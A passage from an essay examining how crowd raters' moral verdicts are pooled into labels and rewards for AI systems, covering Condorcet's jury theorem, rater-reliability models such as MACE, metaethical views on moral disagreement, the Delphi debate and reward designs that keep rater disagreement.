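The bottom row is the top row in reverse. Pooling magnifies whatever tendency the raters have, so 101 people who are each right 40% of the time are almost certain to choose the wrong answer together. With more than two options, the correct one can win without a majority, because it only needs more votes than each other option. On a question with five answers, like the one in Scruples, raters who are each right 30% of the time could still choose the correct answer together.

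Once the votes are in, the majority's chance of being right depends on its margin. If *d* is the number of votes by which it won, that chance is

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)^*d*),

a formula that *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) uses to warn against quoting a panel's general accuracy for a close vote. Fourteen advisers who are each right 70% of the time give a correct majority 93.8% of the time overall, but 84.5% of the time when they split 8–6. If raters are right 60% of the time, a 3–2 vote about the sister who reported her brother leaves the majority with a 60% chance of being right, no better than one rater. A 55–46 vote has a margin of nine and would be right about 97% of the time. That is a lot of confidence to place in a nearly even split, and it comes entirely from the assumption that every rater has a 60% chance on this particular case.

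### When raters make the same mistakes

Raters who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes, because they may have read the same misleading description or grown up with the same prejudice. The usual way to express the effect is an effective number of raters. If the correlation between any two raters' answers is γ, then *n* of them estimate an average as precisely as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)γ)

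independent raters would. With a correlation of 0.1, 101 raters carry the information of about nine. *Odds Law* (2026) points out that the effective number can never exceed 1/γ, so at this correlation even a thousand raters are worth only about ten.

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) does something close to putting this number back into Condorcet's theorem, using a normal approximation. For 101 raters who are right 60% of the time, this gives a correct majority about 73% of the time, instead of the 98% expected if they were independent. But *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) reviews later extensions of the theorem, which show that a single correlation figure doesn't determine how accurate a majority will be. In each row of the next table, raters are right 60% of the time on average and the correlation between them is 0.1. The rows differ in how the raters'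 accuracy varies from case to case.

| How often raters are right | Majority of 101 is right | Majority of a huge crowd is right |
|---|---|---|
| 75.5% on half the cases, 44.5% on the other half | 57% | 50% |
| 65.2% on nine cases in ten, 13.5% on the tenth | 90% | 90% |
| 86.8% on a quarter of cases, 51.1% on the rest | 69% | 100% |

The last column follows from the theorem in *Odds Law* that a huge crowd is wrong on exactly those cases where its members are right less than half the time. In the first row, adding raters lowers accuracy from 60% for a single rater to 50% for a huge crowd.

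Researchers can measure shared error directly if they have an answer key. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) describes a panel of nine AI judges that labelled 1,000 items with known labels. The researchers worked out how often each judge confused one label with another, simulated a panel with the same error rates but independent votes, and compared the two panels' accuracy. The nine judges were worth about two independent ones. The calculation needs the correct label for every item, so nobody can repeat it for the sister's case.

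### The theorem's conditions and moral judgment

The next section covers whether moral questions have correct answers. The theorem can apply even if moral facts don't exist independently of people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a standard that a society has constructed is enough, provided it was in place before the vote. But the raters must be answering the same question. If they understand "wrong" in different ways, the majority of their combined votes isn't an answer to any one question.

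The other two conditions are hard to meet together. To make raters' errors independent, one has to hold fixed every influence the raters share, such as their upbringing and the wording of the case. But some combinations of those influences will mislead most people. Suppose everyone in a town was mistakenly taught as a child that charging interest is a sin. Given that upbringing, the townspeople's verdicts on a moneylender may well be independent, but most of them will be wrong, even if the same people are right about most other moral questions.

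Real vote shares also vary far more than the simple theorem allows. If everyone had the same 60% chance of being right in each case, large crowds would always split about 60–40. In the trolley study of 42 countries, average approval ranged from 51% for the footbridge to 81% for the switch. If those questions have correct answers, people's chance of finding them differs from case to case.

The votes don't show on which side of one half that chance lies. An 81–19 split is what one would see if people were right 81% of the time about this case, and equally what one would see if they were right 19% of the time. For a very large crowd, the majority's chance of being right therefore becomes

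(cases where the crowd splits this way and is right) / (all cases where it splits this way).

The formula no longer includes the number of raters. If majorities of 55% are right in three out of four cases, this majority has a 75% chance of being right, whether a thousand raters voted or a million.

A weaker version of the theorem assumes only that raters are at least as likely to be 55% accurate on a case as 45%, at least as likely to be 80% accurate as 20%, and so on. Larger groups then still produce more accurate majorities, but their accuracy levels off below certainty. The assumption seems fair for ordinary morality, where most people can recognise cruelty or theft. The theorem helps little with contested cases, because it guarantees only that a narrow majority is no more likely to be wrong than right. A builder who deliberately collects contested cases also collects the ones where raters'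 accuracy, if they have any, is closest to 50% or below it.

### Inferring reliability from agreement

Without an answer key, dataset builders often estimate how reliable each rater is from the votes themselves. The standard method dates from 1979 and takes its name from the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene. It treats the correct answers and the raters' error rates as two unknowns and estimates each from the other:

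1. Take the majority's answer on each case as a provisional correct answer.
2. Count how often each rater gives each wrong answer, measured against those provisional answers.
3. Work out the answers again, giving more weight to raters with lower error rates.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until nothing changes.

When two answers are equally common and a rater is equally likely to mistake either one for the other, the rater's weight is the log-odds of being right. A rater with an estimated accuracy of 95% therefore counts about seven times as much as one with 60%.

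MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation) uses a simpler model of rater error. In its model, a rater either gives the correct answer on a case or "spams", which means answering from a personal habit, such as always clicking "no". The program estimates how often each rater spams and what their habit is. Both methods work well for questions such as whether a photograph shows a dog, where raters who disagree with a reliable majority have usually made a mistake.

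Suppose ten workers judge 100 acts and all agree on 60 of them. On the other 40, the same two workers always answer "not wrong", for reasons they could defend, while the other eight answer "wrong". The two dissenters match the majority 60% of the time. A careless worker who reads one case in five and tosses a coin for the rest would match it just as often and get about the same reliability score. In MACE, the dissenters' 40 answers look like those of someone who habitually clicks "not wrong".

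The votes do contain a clue to the difference, because the two dissenters agree with each other on every case, whereas two careless workers would agree on only about half. But neither method can use this clue, because both assume that raters' mistakes are independent once the correct answer is known. They also can't detect an error that everyone shares. If all ten workers had the same prejudice, all ten would receive high scores. The Dawid–Skene model would fit the votes exactly as well if every correct answer were reversed and each rater's accuracy were 5% instead of 95%. The program arrives at the 95% solution because it starts from the majority's answers.

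Lourie and colleagues vetted the workers for Scruples with MACE, which assumes a single correct answer for every pair. That assumption conflicts with their argument that many moral situations are naturally divisive and that models should predict the whole label distribution. The damage may be small, since few of the pairs contain a real dilemma. Lourie and colleagues don't report how many workers failed or whether those who did tended to agree with each other, which would be the simplest way to check whether the vetting excluded dissenters.

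Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested such filters in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, using two datasets where other quality checks had already identified the spammers. In one, 19 of the 123 people who rated 350 items for harmful language were spammers. In the other, 40 of the 207 crowd workers who answered 16 questions about their experience of the work were spammers. The researchers ranked people by MACE, by average kappa with other raters and by a third agreement-based method, then removed the lowest-ranked.

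The filters often removed people who disagreed instead of spammers. On the survey of workers, no filter classified people more accurately than removing nobody. On the harmful-language ratings, MACE and kappa did slightly better than removing nobody, but only when they removed fewer than about 10% of raters. Once more than about 5% of raters were removed, every method moved the average rating away from that of the genuine raters. Most spammers answered like anyone else, and the few who stood out tended to repeat one answer, while genuine raters varied theirs. Neither dataset contains moral verdicts, and the original quality checks may have mislabelled some people. Still, rating harmful language is similar enough to moral judgment that a builder would be unwise to reject a fifth of the raters for low agreement.

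One possible repair is to let each group of raters have its own correct answer. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, extended MACE in this way and tested it on 500 items, each with five simulated votes drawn from a pool of 150 raters, a fifth of them in a minority group. As the groups differed on more items, Dawid–Skene, MACE and a plain majority vote still recovered the majority group's answers but did increasingly badly on the minority's. The extended model recovered most of both groups' answers. Its estimates of each rater's reliability correlated with the true values at 0.81, compared with 0.58 for MACE.

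The simulation gives the new model an advantage because everyone in a simulated group shares one opinion, as the model assumes. Real groups of moral raters are less uniform. In D3CODE, people from the same region, or with similar moral outlooks, agreed with each other only slightly more than with outsiders. The model also needs each rater's group as an input, and would still give a lower score to anyone who disagrees with their own group. Even when it works perfectly, it recovers only the two groups' opinions and cannot determine which group is right.

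### The surprisingly popular answer

Drazen Prelec of MIT and his colleagues developed a method that can overrule the majority without knowing who the experts are. According to MIT, each person gives the answer they think is right and predicts what most people will say. The method then picks the answer that gets more votes than people predicted.

Princeton Engineering illustrates the method with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The correct answer is no, because the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose 65% of people say yes and expect 90% of people to agree with them. The other 35% know that this is a common mistake, so they expect 80% to say yes. The average prediction is then 86.5% for "yes" and 13.5% for "no". The method picks "no" because it got 35% of the votes, more than predicted. Asking people to predict others' answers adds evidence that votes alone lack,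 because people who know the right answer often also know that many others get it wrong, while people who get it wrong expect most others to agree with them.

According to Scientific American's *Hive Mind*, the original experiments covered state capitals, trivia, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, and the method made 21% to 35% fewer errors than majority voting or methods based on people's confidence. The researchers could look up the answers in all four subjects. None of the experiments involved moral questions, and researchers could not count errors in the same way in a moral version.

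The reasoning seems to carry over to some moral cases. The first people to object to an accepted practice usually know the standard defence of it and expect to be outvoted, while most other people have never heard the objection. But the same pattern can arise when neither side has any insight. Suppose 5% of a population belongs to a sect that considers dancing wrong. Its members know they are unusual and predict that 10% of people will share their view. Everybody else has barely heard of the sect and predicts 1%. The average prediction is about 1.5%, and because the actual figure of 5% is higher, the method gives "dancing is wrong" as the answer.

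Prelec's condition is that the crowd must have enough information to determine the answer. That is safe to assume for state capitals, but it is in dispute for the sister's case. Existing moral datasets are also poorly suited to testing the method. Social Chemistry 101 asks workers what share of people would accept a rule but not whether they accept it themselves, while most datasets of verdicts record raters' own judgments but not their estimates of how others would judge. Someone building a dataset with both answers could at least test whether surprisingly popular verdicts gain support once raters have heard the arguments, although a verdict that gains support may still be wrong.

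### What pooling does well

Pooling removes random error effectively. In the easy case described earlier, where 15% of raters answer at random and 95% of the careful ones say "wrong", a single rater's label would differ from the careful majority's verdict about 12% of the time, while a majority label from five raters would differ only about 1% of the time. Much of everyday morality consists of cases like this, for which a majority label is a cheap and sensible choice.

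Pooling raters is also a good way to find out what the public thinks. A random sample of 1,000 people estimates a 60–40 split to within about three percentage points, whether or not anyone's opinion is right. Members of the Moral Machine team defend their project on this ground in Behavioral Scientist's *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*. They reject the idea that whatever is popular is right, and propose only that such surveys give policymakers more information about their constituents' views. The main threat to this modest claim is unrepresentative sampling.

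Sometimes a fair compromise is the goal. A chatbot that serves millions of people has to give the sister some answer, and giving every rater an equal say may justify that answer better than its builder's private opinion would. This argument doesn't require the majority to be more accurate, but it does make the choice of pooling rule a question of fairness. Majority vote, the usual rule, then looks less attractive, because if the same 51% wins every contested case, the other 49% never gets its way. Drawing a rater at random for each case would give both groups their share, and a Borda count favours replies that few people strongly object to. Averaging ratings can produce a compromise that nobody supports, as when half the raters answer 0, half answer 10 and the dataset records a 5.

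### Testing whether raters converge

Facts, reasons, time or discussion should bring raters closer together if they disagree because they lack information or haven't thought a case through, but not if they disagree because they value different things. The easiest test is to fill in a missing fact, such as the brother's job, in different ways and poll raters on each version. If they are much less divided on each version than on the original, the original majority label was an average over the different cases they had imagined.

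Time alone has produced little lasting change in moral ratings. When Rehren's participants judged the same dilemmas a week apart, many ratings moved, but they tended to move back. Showing raters each other's reasons may have more effect. In the logical-inference data that Chew and colleagues used, annotators rechecked each other's answers and saw the explanation each answer's author had given. In a typical case, the chance that they accepted an answer was about 90%. This is better described as tolerance than convergence, because an annotator could accept two incompatible answers to the same item as reasonable. A moral rater might likewise find both sides' reasons sensible and keep the same verdict.

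*Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates* (Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues, 2019) reports a large experiment on discussion of moral questions. Crowds at live events in two countries rated, from 0 to 10, how acceptable a controversial action was in each of four scenarios, one of which concerned abortion after 20 weeks. They also said how confident they were. The first study had 3,288 participants and the second had 582. Participants then formed groups of three, discussed each scenario for up to two minutes, and wrote down a shared rating if they could agree on one. Finally, each person rated the scenarios again in private.

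Depending on the scenario, between 34% and 56% of people initially chose either 0 or 10. Groups were more likely to agree when their ratings were closer together, when the people at the extremes were unsure, and when the person in the middle was confident. The person in the middle also had the most influence on the shared rating, more than a simple or confidence-weighted average would give them. Navajas and colleagues conclude that groups reached agreement through a confident moderate who mediated between the two sides.

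Discussion changed private opinions too. The members at each extreme moved their final ratings towards the opposite extreme's starting point, but only in groups that reached agreement. The researchers also had 98 people rate the scenarios twice without discussion, and found that second thoughts alone could not explain several of the results.

None of this shows that the groups were finding correct answers. The average rating in a group became more moderate in 42.5% of debates and more extreme in 41.1%, although the moderating shifts were somewhat larger. A group's final rating also depended on its members' starting ratings. In a group that starts at 0, 9 and 10, the average is 6.3 but the middle person is at 9. When lopsided groups like this reached agreement, they were less likely than other agreeing groups to become more moderate. By the same pattern, a group that starts at 0, 1 and 10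 would tend to settle near 1. Two groups could therefore discuss the same scenario and each reach a consensus, but on opposite verdicts.

The experiment may understate what discussion can do. Two minutes is little time to argue about abortion, and asking a group for a shared number encourages its members to compromise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that deliberation usually improves judgment because members pool their evidence and perspectives, but adds that groups can spread misleading evidence or follow a bad leader. Discussion also gives raters more influences in common, so agreement among ten raters is weaker evidence after they talk than before.

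A more informative experiment would compare the final verdicts of many separate groups. If groups that started in different places ended closer together, something about the case would be moving them in the same direction. To help identify the cause, the experiment could show some raters only how others had voted, some only the arguments, and some only additional facts. If raters who see only the votes move as far as those who read the arguments, they are probably conforming. Recruiting raters from societies with different religions and histories would also make shared upbringing a less likely explanation for any convergence that the arguments produced.

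## What disagreement implies if there are moral facts, and if there are not

If many separate groups of raters argued about the sister and all came to think she did wrong, they might have discovered a moral fact, or they might merely have come to share an attitude. Which of these is possible depends on what moral judgments are about. Philosophers haven't settled that question, which belongs to metaethics, the study of whether moral truths exist and what they would consist in. But anyone who calls a label "correct" is relying on some answer, because each main view gives the word a different meaning.

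### What a vote is evidence of

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?* (Enoch, 2008) defends a strong version, in which these truths also can't be reduced to facts about nature. If the sister did wrong in this sense, she would still have done wrong if every rater had approved. A 60–40 vote then shows that at least 40% of the raters are mistaken, but it doesn't show which side is mistaken. A unanimous vote is better evidence, but it can still be wrong, because something other than the truth may have caused the agreement. Enoch mentions the view that evolution explains much of what people agree on. Evolution could have made people reluctant to harm their relatives whether or not harming them is wrong.

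Realists don't have to believe that every moral question has an answer. Enoch points out that treating contested cases as the ones without answers adds mistakes instead of removing them. If there is no fact about whether the sister did wrong, raters on both sides are mistaken, and a dataset that offers only "wrong" and "not wrong" has no correct label for her case.

Relativists hold that the truth of a moral claim depends on the standards of a person or group. In the simplest version, "she did wrong" means only that the speaker disapproves, so all five of her raters could be right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021), a common objection is that this view implies that people who obviously disagree are not disagreeing at all. In other versions, the claim's truth depends on a community's standards, so people who share those standards can still contradict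 each other.

Suppose 60% of a dataset's raters come from a community that puts honesty before family loyalty, and the rest come from one that puts family loyalty first. Everyone applies their own community's standards correctly. The majority label for the sister is "wrong", but it would have been "not wrong" if the builder had recruited 60% from the second community. MMLU's moral questions partly avoid this problem by specifying American standards in 2020. This gives a relativist a more definite target, although Americans don't all share one set of standards and can misapply the ones they have.

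Constructivists identify moral truth with what people would agree on under suitable conditions, such as being fully informed and impartial. Actual votes are evidence of that agreement only to the extent that the raters meet those conditions. Removing raters who misread the scenario brings a dataset closer to the conditions on almost any account of them, but other choices about which raters to count are harder to defend as neutral. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers often treat emotion as a distorting influence on moral judgment, while some accounts give it a useful role. A builder who discounts raters moved by sympathy for the brother may get a different label from a builder who keeps them, and the votes can't show which builder has chosen the right conditions.

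For expressivists, a moral verdict expresses an attitude such as disapproval, and moral disagreement is a clash of attitudes. One rater wants people in the sister's position to speak up, and another wants them to keep quiet. The votes are direct evidence of these attitudes, and there is no further fact for them to be evidence of. Many expressivists still call some verdicts true or correct, but they take this to be a way of endorsing those verdicts. On their view, a developer who says that a verifier is 90% correct is mostly saying that he agrees with 90% of its verdicts.

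Error theorists such as J. L. Mackie think that moral claims are meant to describe objective values, but that no such values exist. On this view, every claim that an act is wrong is false, so a verifier that always answered "not wrong" would, taken literally, never make a mistake. Mackie accepted that people can still judge correctly relative to a stated standard. Judges at a sheepdog trial, for example, can award the right marks under the competition's rules without believing that those rules are objectively valid. A moral label can be correct in the same way if the builder says whose rules it follows.

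### Mackie's argument from disagreement

Enoch rejects the argument that there is no fact about whether slavery is wrong because the ancient Greeks accepted it and we don't. He points out that the Greeks may have been mistaken. Mackie's more careful argument, published in 1977, compares two explanations of why moral codes vary. One is that people perceive objective values, but most people perceive them very badly. The other is that moral codes reflect ways of life, so that people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, and not the other way round. Mackie finds the second explanation more plausible. He thinks scientific disagreement is different, because it arises when scientists have too little evidence to choose between theories.

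Even if Mackie is right that people's moral opinions come from their ways of life, moral facts could still exist. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, his explanation removes one possible reason for believing in moral facts without giving a direct reason to deny them. A realist could therefore accept this explanation and still believe in moral facts, which Enoch calls a very small comfort. The possibility that such facts exist would not help someone building a moral verifier, because labels made from these opinions would carry no information about the facts.

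Most realists instead try to explain the disagreement in ways that leave people some access to moral truth. One explanation is that many apparently moral disputes are really about nonmoral facts. Two people may differ over the death penalty because they disagree about whether it deters murder. Likewise, the raters who judged the sister's case may be picturing different jobs for her brother. Enoch accepts that such cases reduce the amount of moral disagreement but thinks it very unlikely that they account for all of it. He says that teaching a Nazi about the physiology of pain would not turn him into a supporter of human rights.

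Enoch puts more weight on self-interest. The philosophers Peter Singer and Peter Unger argue that people in rich countries should give away almost everything they own to relieve famine. If they are right, self-interest would easily explain why nearly everyone believes otherwise. It also helps explain why people disagree more about morality than about mathematics, where a false theorem seldom benefits anybody. And it predicts who will hold which view. Enoch says it would have been surprising if the American South had condemned slavery and the North had defended it.

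Self-interest explains crowdsourced disagreement less well. Raters of trolley problems and strangers' quarrels gain nothing from their answers, yet they often disagree. Their interests could still affect their verdicts indirectly. For instance, a rater who once exaggerated his own qualifications might be more lenient towards someone else who did. Someone building a reward model could test this by asking raters whether they had been in a similar position and checking whether the answers predict their verdicts. Enoch also lists poor reasoning, manipulation by others and failure to imagine another person's situation as possible causes of disagreement. He admits that these explanations are only sketches, but adds that Mackie's side has to rule them out before claiming to have a better explanation.

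Some philosophers have looked for disagreements that would survive all such corrections. John Doris, Alexandra Plakias and Stephen Stich point to research that found white Southerners in the United States more accepting than white Northerners of violence in response to an insult. The researchers traced the difference to settlers from herding societies, where a reputation for retaliation protected a family's cattle. Neither side seems to be missing a fact. But Doris and his colleagues present the case as tentative, and a realist can reply that one or both groups have not reflected on their views carefully enough.

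How convincing Mackie's explanation seems also depends on what one already believes. Enoch imagines two careful people, Joan and John, who do the same long calculation and get different answers. We would infer that at least one of them slipped, even if we couldn't find the slip, rather than that arithmetic has no facts, because we already believe that sums have one right answer. Someone who already accepts moral realism can treat an apparently faultless moral disagreement in the same way. This reasoning lets a realist conclude that some raters made a mistake, but it doesn't show that the mistaken raters were the minority, as a dataset builder assumes when filtering by agreement.

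Another version of the argument starts from the lack of a method for settling moral disputes. Enoch replies that people do have methods, such as drawing analogies and imagining themselves in another's place. None is guaranteed to convince everyone, but he sees no reason why a fact should depend on there being a method everyone accepts. This seems right as a defence of realism. But the missing method is the main problem for a moral verifier, because even if there were a right answer about the sister, we would still need a way to check it.

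Arguments from disagreement also risk proving too much. Philosophers disagree about causation, free will and Mackie's argument itself. If persistent disagreement showed that a question has no answer, then the question of whether Mackie's argument works would have no answer. Enoch does concede that disagreement deprives realists of some support, because wide agreement about morality would have been evidence in their favour.

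### McGrath's argument about moral knowledge

The philosopher Sarah McGrath argues that disagreement can threaten moral knowledge even if moral facts exist. Sherman (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, sets out and challenges her argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Many people reject your answers to hotly contested moral questions.
2. You have no more reason to think that they are in error than that you are.
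3. If you are in that position about a belief, the belief is not knowledge.
4. So your answers to those questions are not knowledge.

The second step needs the most support. In science, a layperson can often defer to experts, but McGrath argues that we can't identify moral experts, because there is no independent and uncontroversial check on who gets moral questions right and because moral philosophers haven't converged on answers. The replies to Mackie are less effective here, since knowing that somebody in a dispute is biased doesn't tell you that it is the other side.

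| Reply | Effect on Mackie's argument | Effect on McGrath's argument |
|---|---|---|
| People disagree about non-moral facts | Leaves less moral disagreement to explain | Blocks step 2 if you can show that your facts are better |
| Self-interest distorts moral judgment | Gives a rival explanation | Blocks step 2 if you can show that the other side is more biased |
| Some questions have no answer | Explains a few disputes | None, since nobody can know an answer that doesn't exist |
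| You may reasonably keep your view when an equally able person disagrees | None | Blocks step 3 |
| Nearly everyone agrees on some moral claims | Leaves less disagreement to explain | Limits the conclusion to contested questions |

King (2011) argues in *McGrath on Moral Knowledge* that McGrath's key premise lacks support and is probably false. Sherman reports that McGrath, replying to King, accepted that the abolitionists had good reason to trust their own judgment over their opponents', because money from the slave trade gave the opponents a motive to see nothing wrong with it. But she asked whether any present controversy is as one-sided. Sherman tentatively argues that supporters of same-sex marriage and of equality between men and women are in a position like the abolitionists' today.

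The third step relies on an idea close to conciliationism, the view that you should become less confident when someone equally well placed to judge disagrees with you. Critics of conciliationism think it can be reasonable to stay just as confident. They also point out that able philosophers reject the view, so by its own standard its supporters should be less confident in it.

Sherman also uses a Gallup poll of Americans to show what would follow if we treated everyone's moral judgment as equally credible. We should then more or less suspend judgment on abortion and doctor-assisted suicide, where opinion was most evenly divided. A large majority considered human cloning wrong, so Sherman would have to give up his own tentative view that nothing is inherently wrong with it and become confident of the opposite. This reasoning is close to a philosophical defence of majority labels, with "don't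 know" as the label for evenly split cases. Awkwardly, if people in the past count equally too, and most of them accepted slavery, the same rule would require us to doubt that slavery is wrong unless we can show that we are better placed to judge.

Disagreement can also count against a claim to knowledge without anyone comparing themselves with an opponent. Some philosophers think a belief is knowledge only if the method that produced it could not easily have produced a false one. If other people used the same method and reached a different answer, that is evidence that the method could easily have gone wrong, but it is hard to tell when two people have used the same method. Rehren's repeated surveys partly avoid this difficulty because someone who judges the same dilemma twice in a week has presumably not changed methods. Participants changed sides much less often on killing a patient for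 his organs than on the gas dilemma, so by this test they are more likely to know the answer to the organ dilemma.

### Philosophers as raters

Ordinary raters may disagree because they have thought about a case only briefly. Disagreement among philosophers should be more informative, because they have studied the arguments and had years to reflect. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, David Bourget and David Chalmers asked professional philosophers about the trolley problems. About 63% favoured diverting the trolley and 13% opposed it. About 22% favoured pushing the man off the footbridge and 56% opposed it. The rest gave other answers or none.

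Two randomly chosen philosophers who took a side would agree 72% of the time about the switch and 60% about the footbridge. For the public, the figures from the 42-country trolley study are 69% and 50%. Philosophers agree somewhat more than the public does, but not nearly enough for their judgments to serve as the correct answers. The comparison is rough because the philosophers said what one ought to do, while the public said what is acceptable, and a person may think pushing the man is acceptable but not required.

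Philosophers agree even less about moral theory. In the same survey, about 37% accepted or leaned towards virtue ethics, 32% deontology and 31% consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. Some chose more than one. A developer who hired philosophers to write labels from a theory would therefore get different labels depending on whom they hired. However, many of the philosophers surveyed don't work on ethics.

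Training also doesn't seem to protect philosophers from irrelevant influences. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found in 2012 that the order in which they presented cases affected philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's, and affected which general principles the philosophers later endorsed. In a second study, published in 2015, the effects were no smaller among philosophers who claimed expertise on those issues, or when participants had to pause and consider other ways of describing the case.

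These results make philosophers' verdicts less trustworthy as labels, but they also weaken the argument from philosophers' disagreement against moral realism. That argument is strongest if philosophers are close to ideal judges, and ideal judges would not change their minds because the questions came in a different order. Derek Parfit gave another reason for patience, since people have pursued moral reasoning free of religion for only a short time and may yet converge. Singh goes further and argues that neither agreement nor disagreement among experts is evidence against moral realism.

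### The dispute over Delphi

In 2021, Liwei Jiang and colleagues released Delphi, a model trained on the Commonsense Norm Bank to answer moral questions. A user could type "killing a bear" and get "It's wrong", then add "to save your child" and get "It's okay". Talat, Blix and colleagues argued in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022) that no such system would be safe, however accurate it became.

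Talat and colleagues mainly object that Delphi turns a description of what people think into a prescription. Jiang and colleagues had called it a model of "descriptive ethics", but it gave users answers about what was right and wrong. Talat and colleagues compare this with a famous contest to guess the weight of an ox, in which the average guess was very close. They argue that morality has no single answer that anyone can verify the way they can weigh an ox. They also point out that prejudice against Roma people is a majority view in some parts of Europe, and that a model trained on votes there could learn it as the correct view.

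Talat and colleagues also object that nobody has the authority to give Delphi's answers. Moral views improve when people challenge them, as views on slavery did, and a person who makes a moral claim can be asked to defend it. Delphi recombines the judgments of crowd workers who have no control over the result, so users have nobody to argue with or hold responsible. They add that a diversity of views is valuable in a survey, but that conflicting views make a system inconsistent if it is meant to give correct moral answers.

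Jiang and colleagues defended Delphi as a bottom-up attempt to capture people's judgments, and the website carried a warning that Delphi's outputs were not advice for humans. Talat and colleagues answered that, in the same paper, Jiang and colleagues had also written of giving machines a moral textbook and suggested that Delphi could reason about equity. According to Clausen and colleagues, Delphi's creators favoured a hybrid approach in later work, in which moral principles constrain what a system learns from human judgments.

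*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, makes the narrower claim that Delphi predicts the moral judgments of participants in the United States. It acknowledges the system's biases and limited awareness of other cultures. It also bases the approach on the work of John Rawls, who proposed building moral theory from people's judgments. But Rawls wanted the considered judgments of competent people who had looked into the facts and had nothing to gain, and crowd workers' reactions to one-line descriptions are a poor substitute.

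The criticism of averaging doesn't depend on there being no moral facts. A realist can say that the sister's case has a right answer, just as the ox has a weight, and still object that nobody can check whether the raters' errors cancel out. Talat and colleagues seem to go too far when they say that giving a moral judgment is normative in any context. "Most American raters would call this wrong" is a claim about Americans that a poll could disprove. Delphi's "It's wrong" left out whose judgment it was predicting, and saying whose it was would answer part of the objection.

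A developer who uses predictions of raters' judgments to control another system, as Hendrycks and colleagues did with their game-playing agent, needs a separate justification for doing so. The predictions may describe the raters accurately, but the developer chooses to penalise whatever the raters condemn. One possible justification is that the people affected by the system are entitled to have it follow their norms.

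## Reward designs that keep the disagreement

Developers can build raters' disagreement into the reward instead of letting training average it away. There are several ways to do this, and they train different behaviour on contested cases. In the earlier example, the chatbot could advise the sister to report her brother (A), urge him to confess (B) or say nothing (C). Suppose 55% of raters rank A over B over C, while 45% rank B over C over A. A wins 55–45 against each of the others, so training on majority labels would produce a chatbot that always gives A. A standard reward model trained on every vote would favour B, because such models rank replies by Borda count.

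### Training on label distributions

The simplest change is to keep the vote counts. The model is given a case and predicts the share of raters who chose each answer, and its reward falls as its prediction gets further from the actual shares. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that where annotators genuinely disagree, the distribution of their answers is the ground truth rather than a noisy version of it. For moral labels, this is correct only if the aim is to predict people's judgments.

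The reward formula can determine whether a model learns how raters are split or only the majority label. Suppose 55% of raters prefer A to B, and the model predicts that a share *q* of them do. The reward compares *q* with one random rater's vote *v*, which is 1 for A and 0 for B. If the reward is 1 − (*q* − *v*)², its average is highest at *q* = 0.55, so the model learns the true split. If the reward is 1 − |*q* − *v*|, its average is 0.45 + 0.1*q*, which is highest at *q* = 1, so the model learns to predict that every rater prefers A.

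A prediction of 55% can also mean either that the population is almost certainly divided or that people probably agree, but it is unclear on which answer. Lourie and colleagues distinguish these cases by having the model predict a Dirichlet distribution over the possible splits. Parameters of 55 for A and 45 for B mean that the population almost certainly splits close to 55–45, so two raters would agree about 51% of the time. Parameters of 0.55 and 0.45 have the same average, but imply that two raters would agree about 75% of the time. The change takes one line of code and needs vote counts instead of majority labels. It can't work for most of Social Chemistry, where most cases have a single vote, because one vote gives no information about whether a second rater would agree.

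*SHALA-LLM* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning method for training language models to match annotators' label distributions, with extra weight on the most ambiguous items. The method improved the match with those distributions and ordinary classification scores on logical inference and emotion recognition. Neither task involves moral verdicts, and the experiments don't cover open-ended replies such as advice. According to the paper, a label distribution also may not reflect why annotators disagree, such as differences in expertise or background.

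Even a perfect prediction of the split doesn't settle what a chatbot should tell the sister. The chatbot could give the most popular reply, so everyone in her position hears A. It could draw replies in proportion to the raters' first choices, so 55% hear A and 45% hear B. Or it could tell her how people divide and leave the decision to her.

### Predicting a spread of scores

The range of scores that Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed as a remedy for hidden context comes from a method they call distributional preference learning. It uses ordinary comparisons and doesn't need to know who made them. In one version, the reward model gives each reply a mean μ and a standard deviation σ and treats the score as a draw from a normal distribution. The probability that a rater prefers *a* to *b* is then

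*P* = Φ((μ(*a*) − μ(*b*)) / √(σ(*a*)² + σ(*b*)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. A second version gives a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores.

Estimating the spread takes votes on more than one pair. A 55–45 vote fits a gap of 0.18 between the means with standard deviations of 1 just as well as a gap of 1.8 with standard deviations of 10. In the sister's case, everyone prefers B to C, so the spreads of B and C must be small compared with the gap between them. People are divided between A and each of the others, so A's spread must be large. For example, means of 10, 0 and −5 for A, B and C, with standard deviations of 100, 1 and 1, predict that A beats B 54% of the time and C 56% of the time, and that B almost always beats C. A single score for each option couldn't fit all three votes so closely.

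The developer must then choose which part of the range to use as the reward. A has the highest mean. Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest a cautious alternative, the score that a reply has only a 1% chance of falling below. That score is about −223 for A, −2 for B and −7 for C, so the chatbot would learn to give B. A standard reward model would also score B highest, but as a side effect of the Borda count rather than because anyone had decided to avoid divisive replies.

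Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on the pooled helpfulness and harmlessness votes in HH-RLHF, using the same jailbreaks as before. They also measured how often each reward model scored the reply that raters had found more helpful higher than the other reply.

| Reward model trained on the pooled votes | Preferred the harmful reply | Agreed on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
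| Normal distribution, mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, lowest 1% | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Evenly spaced scores, mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
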